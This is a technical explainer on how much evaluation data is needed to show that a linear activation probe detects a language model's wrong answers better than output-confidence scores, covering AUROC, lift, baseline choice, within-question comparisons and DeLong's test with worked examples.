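# How much evaluation data it takes to show that an activation probe beats output confidence

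## Probes, output confidence and the AUROC

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts something about the model's behaviour, most often whether an answer is wrong. Output confidence, which can be used to make the same prediction, is any score computed from what the model outputs, such as the probability it assigned to its own answer. Researchers use both to flag doubtful answers and to decide when a model should decline to answer. Most kinds of output confidence require almost no extra computation, because the probabilities are a by-product of generating the text. A probe needs access to the network's internals and labelled answers to learn from, so it is worth having only if it adds to what output confidence already provides. How much evaluation data it takes to show this is a statistical question, and much of the vocabulary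 for it comes from medicine, where radiologists had to compare diagnostic techniques in the same way.

### What a probe reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Most probes read the residual stream, the running sum of what the layers so far have contributed at that token. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, probed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for signs that irrelevant details in a physics problem would shift the model's confidence. That model has 28 layers, and each produces 3,584 numbers per token.

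A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b the constant, and σ the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The output p estimates the probability that the answer is wrong. To train the probe, a researcher collects answers, checks each against the truth, and uses an optimiser to adjust w and b so that p tends to be high on the wrong answers and low on the right ones. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit how much the probe fits chance patterns in the sample. The language model itself does not change. This is ordinary logistic regression. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed applying such classifiers layer by layer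 to study a network, and found that the classes became easier to separate with a linear rule at deeper layers.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the model Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327+471 and read the residual stream at the equals sign, the last token before the answer. They used 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers. At each of 26 layers, they trained several kinds of small classifier on 70% of the sums and evaluated them on the other 240. In early layers the classifiers did little better than chance at predicting whether the first digit would be right. In late layers most exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the same class. But that margin over guessing doesn't show how well the model's own output probabilities would have done.

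### Scores from the output

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The simplest confidence score is the answer's log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the product of its tokens' probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has a joint probability of 0.4 and a log-probability of −0.92. The unit is the nat, and a drop of 0.5 nats divides the probability by about 1.65. Since every extra token lowers the product, researchers often average the log-probabilities over tokens instead, or report perplexity, the exponential of minus that average (1.58 in this case). An average can hide one very low-probability token in a long answer, so *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of errors in generated code, includes the minimum token probability among its scores.

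Token entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the possible next tokens, depends on the whole distribution and not just on the token the model chose. It is zero when one token has all the probability, 0.33 nats for a 90/10 split between two tokens, and 0.69 nats for an even split. The margin is a cruder measure, equal to the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. If a model answering a multiple-choice question gives "B" a probability of 0.55 and "D" a probability of 0.40, the margin is 0.15.

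Other scores require a further request to the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "True" as the score, which they called P(True). Stated confidence is simpler, since the user just asks the model for a number, but that number can be very inaccurate. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that on questions with a single correct answer, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave an average stated confidence of 94.8% but answered 48% correctly.

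Agreement among resamples takes the most computation, because the researcher draws perhaps 20 answers to the same question and records what share of them match. Wang and colleagues use painkillers to show both its appeal and its weakness. If a model is asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol and names acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples, that answer scores 0.9. If the model is asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, it might name acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times, and acetaminophen then scores 0.3 even though it is a correct answer. Semantic entropy refines the method by grouping the samples by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. This removes differences of wording, but it still treats variation among correct answers as uncertainty.

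None of these scores is reliably the best. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used four of them to decide when a model should reason at length before answering. With GPT-OSS-20B, margin and perplexity beat a random choice, while P(True) and stated confidence often did worse than random. With Qwen3-32B, P(True) did best. A probe that beats one kind of output confidence therefore may not beat the others.

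### Counting pairs

To compare detectors, it helps to have them all point the same way. The event to detect here is a wrong answer, so wrong answers form the positive class, and a confidence score becomes a risk score once its sign is reversed. Each labelled answer is an item. Take eight of them, four wrong and four right, which both detectors have scored:

| Item | Answer | Probe score | Risk score from output confidence |
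|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| W2 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| W3 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| W4 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| R1 | right | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| R2 | right | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| R3 | right | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| R4 | right | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the four wrong answers with each of the four right ones makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and we count the pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score. For the probe, W1 and W2 each outrank all four right answers, W3 outranks three and W4 outranks two, which makes 13 of 16, or 0.8125. For the risk score, the counts for W1 to W4 are 4, 2, 4 and 1, which makes 11 of 16, or 0.6875.

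These fractions are AUROCs. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. With m positives and n negatives,

AUROC = (1/mn) × Σ S(positive, negative)

where the sum runs over all mn pairs and S is 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. A detector that ranks at random gets 0.5 on average and a perfect one gets 1. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows the share of positives a detector catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lax. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the area under this curve and the count over pairs are the same quantity, whatever the distribution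 of the scores.

Lift is the AUROC of the probe minus the AUROC of the baseline on the same items, here 0.8125 − 0.6875 = 0.125. Some studies instead report the AUROC of a classifier that combines the probe and the baseline, minus the AUROC of the baseline alone. Both are called lift, but they measure somewhat different things.

### What the AUROC leaves out

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether a detector is calibrated. A detector is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a risk of 0.8, about 80% are wrong. Halving every probe score in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.8125, although the risk for W1, the most suspicious item, falls to 0.45. But the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for wrong, 0 for right), worsens from 0.18 to 0.25, no better than predicting 0.5 every time.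 Calibration error, another measure that depends on the scores' values, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequency. It can rank detectors in the opposite order from the AUROC. On one benchmark with Llama-3.2-1B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that stated confidence had a higher AUROC than P(True) (0.60 against 0.52) but a worse calibration error (0.57 against 0.39).

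The AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Suppose an operator of the eight-item system will accept no false alarms. The probe then needs a threshold above 0.7 and catches W1 and W2. The risk score needs a threshold above 0.6 and catches W1 and W3. Each detector catches two of the four errors, so the probe has no advantage. If the operator accepts one false alarm, the probe catches three errors and the risk score still catches two.

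Real detectors with nearly equal AUROCs can also perform differently at a given false-alarm rate. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested ways to spot invented names, dates and citations in long answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.712 and semantic entropy 0.714. When each was set to falsely flag 10% of the genuine entities, token entropy caught 30% of the invented ones and semantic entropy 39%. Because a higher AUROC only shows better ranking overall, anyone who needs a particular false-alarm rate should also see the detectors compared at that rate.

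### From a sample to a claim

An AUROC means little if the probe trained on the items it is scored on. The probe of Mishra and colleagues has 3,584 weights and trained on 134 groups of related prompts at a time. A linear classifier with more weights than training examples can nearly always separate its training labels perfectly, even if those labels are random. Researchers therefore use training data to set the weights, selection data to make choices such as which layer to read, and test data only for the final measurement. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, trains one probe per layer, picks the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set, and takes its reported probe scores from a separate test set. Where labels are scarce, researchers usually use cross-validation instead. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes training several probes, each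 without one share of the questions, and scoring every answer with a probe that did not train on its question. The results are called out-of-fold scores.

Even a clean test set is only a sample. Another eight answers from the same model would give another lift, and this variation from sample to sample is sampling error. The standard error measures its typical size: it is the standard deviation that the estimate would show over many repetitions of the study. For a single AUROC, written A, Hanley and McNeil give

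SE = √( (A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) / mn )

where Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outrank one random negative, and Q₂ the probability that one random positive outranks two random negatives. The Q terms are there because pairs that share an item are not independent. In Hanley and McNeil's own example a reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, and achieved an AUROC of 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032. Those scans form 2,958 pairs. Treating the pairs as independent observations would put the standard error near 0.006, less than a fifth of the proper value. The amount of evidence depends on the number of items in each class, and standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of that number, so halving one takes about four times the data.

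In the simplest case, a 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the scans, it runs from 0.83 to 0.96. The 95% means that, over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, insist that it is not the chance that this particular interval contains the true value. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that a high proportion of respondents still get this wrong. Intervals for a lift also narrow with more data. In one of Kirin's tasks, the interval ran from 0.004 to 0.290 with 170 questions and from 0.038 to 0.157 with 510 new ones.

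The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that the true lift is zero and that every other assumption of the analysis holds. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as statistically significant. It is not the probability that the lift is zero, and there may be a lift even when the p-value is large. Greenland and colleagues stress that the assumptions include how the result came to be reported. If a researcher tried twenty layers and published only the best, the usual p-value would be misleading because its calculation does not account for that selection.

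Power is the probability that a study will detect a lift of a stated size if that lift is real. Researchers consider it before they have the data, and many studies aim for 80%. Greenland and colleagues point out that if two independent studies each have 80% power and the effect is real, both will reach significance only 64% of the time. In 32% of cases only one will, which readers may well mistake for a contradiction.

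The lift of 0.125 on these eight items amounts to two pairs, since each pair is worth 1/16, or 0.0625. Compared with the risk score, the probe puts three more pairs in the right order (W2 with R1, W2 with R3, W4 with R3) and gets one wrong that the risk score had right (W3 with R1). Two of the three gains involve R3, a correct answer that happened to have low output confidence. Without R3, the probe and the risk score each order 9 of the 12 remaining pairs correctly, so both AUROCs are 0.75 and the lift is zero. Still, 0.125 would be a large improvement if it held up on new items. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues estimated a lift of 0.033 from 135 groups of prompts, with an interval that included zero.

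## Stating the claim and choosing the baseline

Mishra and colleagues estimated that their probe has a lift of 0.033 over a classifier trained on token entropy, 0.11 over one given only the words of the prompt, and 0.16 over one given the model's written reasoning. Their 135 groups of prompts were enough to establish the two larger lifts but not the smallest. The amount of data a study needs therefore depends on what it compares the probe with. It also depends on the exact claim, because "the probe beats output confidence" can mean several things.

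### Three different claims

The simplest claim is that the probe alone ranks answers better than output confidence does. Its lead in AUROC is the standalone lift, which matters to someone who will use only one of the two detectors. But anyone who runs a probe can usually use output confidence too, so the useful claim for them is that the probe adds information. The combined lift is the gain in AUROC from adding the probe to the baseline. A stronger claim, common in interpretability research, is that the signal is internal, meaning that no feature of the text or the output supplies it.

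*Conditional probing* (2021) expresses the difference between the two lifts in terms of log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the true label). Write H(Y | B) for the lowest log loss that a permitted kind of classifier can reach when it predicts the label Y from the baseline features B, and write A for the activations. Then

standalone gain = H(Y | B) − H(Y | A)

combined gain = H(Y | B) − H(Y | A, B)

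A classifier with both inputs can always use just one of them, so H(Y | A, B) is never larger than H(Y | A) or H(Y | B). The combined gain is therefore never negative and never smaller than the standalone gain. The same holds for AUROC if the inputs are combined optimally. A probe that ranks examples better than output confidence must then also improve on it when the two are combined, but a probe that ranks them worse may still do so.

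The probe may even be useless by itself. Suppose that long answers have lower log-probabilities because they contain more tokens, and that length has no relation to correctness. A probe that measured only length would have an AUROC of 0.5. Combining it with log-probability would still produce a real lift, since the classifier could use it to correct the log-probability for length. Using the token count instead of the probe would produce the same lift.

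In practice a classifier has to learn the combination from limited data, and may learn it badly. Simply adding the two scores in the eight-item table gives an AUROC of 0.75, above the risk score's 0.6875 but below the probe's 0.8125. Early versions of Kirin compressed 24,576 activation values and a handful of confidence features together before fitting the combined classifier. The confidence features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined classifier was effectively the probe alone. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the activations and adding the confidence features afterwards.

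A combined lift is often easier to measure precisely than a standalone lift, because the two classifiers being compared share inputs and so make many of the same errors. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the standalone lift over token entropy had an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Adding activations to a classifier with nine output and prompt measurements gave a combined lift of 0.067, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. The standalone comparison would need about 2.4 times as many groups of prompts to narrow its interval to the same width.

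No single comparison can settle whether a signal is internal, because a reader of the text with enough computing power could in principle reconstruct the activations by running the same model. A study can only show that the probe beats the particular text readers it tested, so the claim is only as strong as the best of them. Kirin's main test used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer, and predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. A fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a model often used for text classification, reached 0.770 from the text alone. A classifier on word frequencies reached 0.641 and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B only 0.552, so the signal would have looked internal if Kirin had tested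 only those two. DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, which makes the match with the probe somewhat fragile, but the match is still enough to make the internal claim doubtful.

### Training the baseline as well

A probe learns from labelled answers how to weight several thousand activation values, whereas a raw confidence score uses no labels. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (since retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in activation space from fifty labelled questions and obtained an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for raw log-probability. That gap of 0.115 reflects both the information in the activations and the benefit of training on labels. A fitted baseline removes the second effect from the comparison. The researcher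 trains a classifier on output confidence with the same labels, training items and cross-validation folds as the probe, and compares the two on the same test items.

Fitting a logistic regression to a single score may improve calibration a great deal, but it keeps the items in the same order, and so leaves the AUROC unchanged, unless the weight is negative. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Qwen3-14B on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Fitting a rising curve from the model's stated confidence to its observed accuracy reduced calibration error from 0.178 to 0.013, while the AUROC stayed at 0.825.

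Fitting a baseline raises its AUROC mainly by combining several scores. Xi and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on stated confidence, token probability, the length of the reasoning and the number of hesitations in it. This reached 0.858 for Qwen and 0.770 for a second model, Ministral-3-8B, where raw stated confidence reached 0.669. Their probes scored 0.948 and 0.919. Using the fitted baseline reduces the standalone lift from 0.123 to 0.090 for Qwen and from 0.250 to 0.149 for Ministral. Both lifts remain large, but around a quarter of the original lift for Qwen and two fifths for Ministral came from using a weaker baseline.

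The kind of classifier used for the baseline matters too. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) computed eleven features of the reasoning text, such as how often the model backtracked and where it placed the final answer. Gradient-boosted trees, which can learn thresholds and interactions, did better with these features than logistic regression. The trees reached AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while the probe reached 0.81 on both. Because the probe was a small transformer, a linear baseline would have been at a disadvantage. The probe's lead was distinguishable from zero but fell short of the 0.05 minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had set beforehand, although adding the probe's score to the eleven features did raise the AUROC. Setting a minimum in advance is good practice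 because, with enough data, almost any lift will be distinguishable from zero.

More features don't always make a stronger baseline. A classifier using the nine measurements of Mishra and colleagues scored 0.705, below the 0.727 of token entropy alone, probably because it had only 134 groups to learn from. Their combined classifier beats that weaker baseline by 0.067 but beats token entropy by only 0.045. In the study by Xi and colleagues, the fitted baseline for Qwen averaged 0.697 over three other benchmarks, below the 0.715 of raw stated confidence. It is safer to fit several baselines, include the raw scores as candidates, and use selection data to choose the strongest.

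### Length, format and difficulty

Answer length, like output confidence, is easy to measure and can predict errors. On 170 grade-school maths problems, Kirin's confidence features had an AUROC of 0.569 and the probe 0.745, an apparent lift of 0.176. But three measures of answer length reached 0.687, and length and confidence together reached 0.731. Against that combined baseline, the probe's standalone lift was 0.014 and its combined lift was 0.066, with an interval from 0.021 to 0.112. Length probably did so well because the token limit cut off long answers, which then counted as wrong. Kirin also found that the point where the probe stopped reading depended on the correct answer, so these figures are more useful for showing that the choice of baseline matters than for estimating lift.

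Difficulty is harder to deal with, because a model makes more errors on hard questions and its activations contain information about the question. In Kirin's logic puzzles, proof depth (the number of rules the model must apply) and prompt length together had an AUROC of 0.686 without access to the answer. Adding those two features to a baseline that had only log-probabilities reduced the combined lift from 0.243 to 0.073, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.162. Because Kirin had seen the first result before making this check, a second test used 1,164 new puzzles and an analysis fixed in advance. Its baseline also included the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The lift fell from 0.153 to 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Even that result depended on how the software divided the questions into cross-validation folds, since the interval excluded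 zero in 16 of 31 random orderings.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. One of its baselines was the question's category, which largely determined accuracy (62.2% in the easiest category, 19.5% in the hardest). Hidden states beat the strongest baseline by at most 3 percentage points at predicting correctness, which was within the variation between folds. They beat a word-frequency classifier by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up.

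Another way to control for difficulty is to compare the detectors separately at each difficulty level. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) did this for three models on the five levels of a mathematics benchmark, using a judge model's probability of "yes" as the baseline. The probe beat the baseline in all 15 cases, by 0.021 to 0.188, but the study gives no intervals for the separate levels.

Whether difficulty belongs in the baseline depends on the purpose. A probe that works by detecting hard questions can help an operator flag doubtful answers, but the operator doesn't need it if prompt length and answer length flag them equally well. Proof depth, human difficulty ratings and the correct option are usually unknown for a new question. Including them in the baseline tests a scientific claim about what the activations contain, and a probe that fails this test could still be useful.

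### How much the output already contains

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, designed a task in which the form of the answer could provide no clues. They wrote out 30 logical structures in each of 20 subject areas, making 600 sets of premises. They paired each set once with the true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit, such as a negation or two swapped terms. This gave 1,200 trials, half valid and half invalid. The model had to say in one word, yes or no, whether the conclusion followed.

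Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. A linear probe, trained on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one in turn, was right 89.8% of the time. Most of this gap came from a badly placed threshold rather than from knowledge the model could not express. The model's margin, the raw output score for "yes" minus the one for "no", was positive on every trial, but it was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones in 88.7% of pairs. Moving the threshold to a single value fitted on the other structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

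AUROC ignores the threshold, so it gives a fairer comparison:

| Model size (parameters) | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe | Standalone lift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.887 | 0.964 | +0.076 | 0.057 to 0.096 |
| 4 billion | 0.979 | 0.989 | +0.010 | 0.001 to 0.019 |
| 8 billion | 0.980 | 0.989 | +0.008 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

The intervals come from resampling whole structures, because trials that share a structure are related. In the smallest model, a logistic probe on activations ranks valid conclusions above single-edit false ones better than the output margin does, on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. This is a claim about standalone lift on synthetic problems, and it doesn't establish that the model works out validity internally. Part of the signal had a simpler source, since negated sentences are often implausible in themselves. When Villuri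 and colleagues removed the premises, which made validity impossible to judge, a probe still reached 0.817. For false conclusions made by swapping roles within a sentence, the probe without premises fell to 0.592 while the full probe reached 0.915, so some of the signal did depend on the premises.

Even a single score needs fitting, because it can rank examples in the wrong direction. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of yes and no, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. The ranking was almost perfect but in reverse order, so a fitted baseline would flip it and raise the AUROC to 0.97.

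Villuri and colleagues then tried the more usual setting, in which models write the conclusion themselves. They trained a baseline on ten features of the visible answer, such as length, format and completeness. When they labelled answers by keyword overlap, this baseline transferred slightly better than the probe (0.870 against 0.856). When two stronger language models judged correctness instead, the baseline for the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.947 under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, against 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe. Combining the two added nothing. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to detect from the text. Before the model had written anything, four features of the question's difficulty beat every probe. None of the three claims had support in this setting, although the probes would have looked impressive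 if compared only with chance.

A stronger baseline leaves a smaller lift, which takes more data to detect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, a lift of 0.010 would need about 58 times as much data as one of 0.076 if all else were equal. But both detectors make few mistakes on the larger models, so the interval at 4 billion parameters is less than half as wide as at 0.6 billion. The smaller lift therefore needs roughly 12 times as much data to be the same number of standard errors above zero. When the baseline is near the ceiling, a detectable lift can still be tiny. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which asked whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826 for Qwen. Adding hidden states to the full baseline gained 0.0016, with an interval above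 zero.

### Across questions and within a question

Evaluations often contain several answers to each question, and the usual AUROC pools them all. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can mislead. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting the first right nine times and the second right once. A detector of correct answers gives 1 to every answer to the first question and 0 to every answer to the second. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it orders 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is 0.90. But it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score, so its AUROC within each question is 0.5.

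Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.5 and the between-question AUROC is 81/82. Any score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of 0.5, because it gives all answers to the same question the same score. λ is tiny in a normal evaluation. With 1,000 questions and the same number of answers to each, at most one right–wrong pair in 1,000 comes from the same question, and with one answer per question there are none. Pooled AUROC then measures almost only how well a detector separates questions.

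Knowing how hard a problem is can be enough for a very good score. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 was right from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. These predictions reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the answer or the wording of the question. Bulut then rebuilt a published probe that uses a model's activations after four tokens of reasoning. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its within-question AUROC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527) on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare. The probe had detected which problems were hard but, on average, not which attempts at the same problem were right.

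Xi and colleagues found a less extreme version. Their probe, trained on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, reads the last token before the answer. On 1,000 test questions with ten answers each, the Qwen probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.948 and a within-question AUROC of 0.743. Over all four of their benchmarks, the within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Counting how many of the ten answers agreed, which is a form of output confidence, gave 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral, so the probe was 0.013 better for Qwen and 0.032 worse for Ministral. Accordingly, picking the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as taking a majority vote.

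Output confidence has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested four token-level scores on five models, and every score separated questions better than it separated answers to the same question. A probe could therefore help distinguish answers to the same question even where its pooled lift is small. In Kirin's second set of puzzles, the probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of same-question pairs, against 52% for the baseline of log-probabilities and question features. Question difficulty cannot explain that difference, but the text can, since a word-frequency classifier reached 75% on the same pairs. In most pairs, the model also committed to the wrong answer sooner than the right one, and the probe's advantage was concentrated in those pairs.

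Choosing among several answers to one question requires the within-question AUROC, but the pooled AUROC can be used to decide which questions to pass to a human. The within-question test needs far more data because only questions with both right and wrong answers contribute. Xi and colleagues could use 1,019 of their 4,000 questions for Qwen. Kirin's 735 held-out answers gave 73 usable pairs from 43 questions, and the interval around the 74% ran from 64% to 83%.

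## Testing a difference in AUROC with DeLong's method

A claim about lift depends on the uncertainty of the difference between two AUROCs, which can be much smaller than the detectors' separate confidence intervals suggest. Researchers often compare the separate intervals anyway and call two detectors indistinguishable if they overlap. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) did this for four detectors of invented answers, none of them a probe, on 200 trivia questions. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a score based on shared words among resampled answers had an AUROC of 0.836 (interval 0.746 to 0.908) and semantic entropy had 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859), which the paper treated as a statistical tie.

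### Why overlap is the wrong check

Two estimates can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The intervals overlap whenever the gap between the estimates is less than 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), but if the estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is smaller than SE₁ + SE₂. With equal standard errors, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant, but the intervals only separate at 3.9. Nicholls (2016), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, describes informal polls in which scientists looked at a chart of two significantly different methods with overlapping error bars. A large majority said the methods were equivalent. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the same mistake among common misreadings of confidence intervals.

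The check is even less suitable when both detectors score the same items. If a sample contains many confidently stated wrong answers, both AUROCs will probably be low, and this shared error cancels out of the difference. Nicholls gives an example in which method A averages 5 and method B averages 4 over ten test cases, each with an interval of ±1. If the results were independent, the interval for the difference would be ±1.41, so the gap would not be significant. But suppose both methods were tested on the same ten cases and A beat B on all of them. Two equally good methods would produce that result about once in a thousand tries.

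For two AUROCs from the same items,

SE(lift) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

where r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates over repeated samples. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.032, the value in Hanley and McNeil's brain-scan example. The smallest lift that counts as significant then depends heavily on the check:

| Check | Smallest significant lift |
|---|---|
| Separate intervals must not overlap | 0.125 |
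| Difference, treated as independent | 0.089 |
| Difference, r = 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Difference, r = 0.8 | 0.040 |
| Difference, r = 0.9 | 0.028 |

At a correlation of 0.8, waiting for the intervals to separate takes about ten times as many items as testing the difference. The effect also appears in real data, where Subhnil and colleagues report an interval of about ±0.006 around the AUROC of one text baseline but only about ±0.003 around the probe's lift over another baseline.

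Separate intervals are sometimes enough to tell whether a difference is significant. Nicholls points out that if they don't overlap, the difference is significant whatever the correlation, and that if one lies entirely inside the other, the difference cannot be significant. Neither case applies to Mittal and Mittal's comparison on Llama. Their intervals imply standard errors of roughly 0.04 and 0.09, so the gap of 0.145 would be significant if the correlation r were above about 0.6. A correlation that high is plausible because both scores use the same resampled answers, but readers would need the per-item scores, which Mittal and Mittal have released, to check it.

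*The First Token Knows* (2026) uses a better check. It resamples the questions and each time recalculates the gap in AUROC between a confidence score taken from the answer's first token and each of three baselines. The gap was significant against the simplest baseline in all six combinations of dataset and model, but against a semantic baseline in only three. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing results by question in the same way when comparing accuracy, and calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no new data.

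### Giving each item a placement value

The standard error of a lift depends on r, the correlation between the two AUROCs, which researchers at first had to approximate. Hanley and McNeil (1983), in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves*, provide a table for converting the correlation between the two sets of ratings into r. The table assumes that the ratings are normally distributed. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, estimate the variance directly from the ranks of the items, so their method needs neither the table nor the assumption.

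DeLong's method rewrites the AUROC, an average over pairs, as an average over items, because pairs that share an item are not independent. Each item gets a placement value. For a positive item, this is the share of negatives that it outranks, and for a negative item, it is the share of positives that outrank it. Ties count as half. The average placement value of the positives equals the AUROC, and so does that of the negatives, because both averages count the same pairs.

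Each item has two placement values, one from the probe and one from the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's value from the probe's gives one difference per item, and the average difference in either class is the lift. This accounts for the pairing, because an item that is equally hard for both detectors has a difference near zero.

The sample lift can miss the true lift because of which positives happened to be in the sample and which negatives did. The lift is the mean of m positive differences, so chance in the choice of positives contributes the usual variance of a mean, s²/m, where s² is the sample variance with m − 1 in the denominator. The negatives contribute in the same way. Since the two classes are separate sets of independent items, the contributions add up:

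Var(lift) ≈ s²(positive differences)/m + s²(negative differences)/n

The standard error of the lift is the square root of this variance. Dividing the lift by its standard error gives z, and the p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable lies at least as far from zero as z. The 95% interval is again the lift plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. An equivalent version estimates the variance of each AUROC and their covariance from the placement values, then calculates the variance of the lift as Var₁ + Var₂ − 2Cov.

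### The eight items

These are the placement values for the four wrong and four right answers:

| Item | Probe | Risk score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| W2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| W3 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |
| W4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| R1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| R3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The differences average 0.125 in each class, which is the lift. For the wrong answers, the squared deviations from 0.125 add up to 0.3125, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 0.1042. For the right answers they add up to 0.1875, which gives 0.0625. So

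Var(lift) = 0.1042/4 + 0.0625/4 = 0.0417

The standard error is 0.204, so z is 0.125/0.204, or about 0.61, and the p-value is 0.54. The interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.53. These eight answers are compatible with a probe that is far better or far worse than output confidence.

A high p-value alone does not show whether two detectors are about equally good or the study was too small to tell. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, advises also reporting the confidence interval for the difference. The interval is narrow and around zero in the first case and wide in the second.

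Ignoring the pairing makes the interval even wider. The standard error is 0.169 for the probe's AUROC and 0.222 for the risk score's. Treating the two AUROCs as if they came from different items gives their difference a standard error of 0.280, an interval from −0.42 to 0.67 and a z of 0.45. The estimated correlation between the two AUROCs is 0.48, and an analyst who ignored it would need about 1.9 times as many items to get the same precision.

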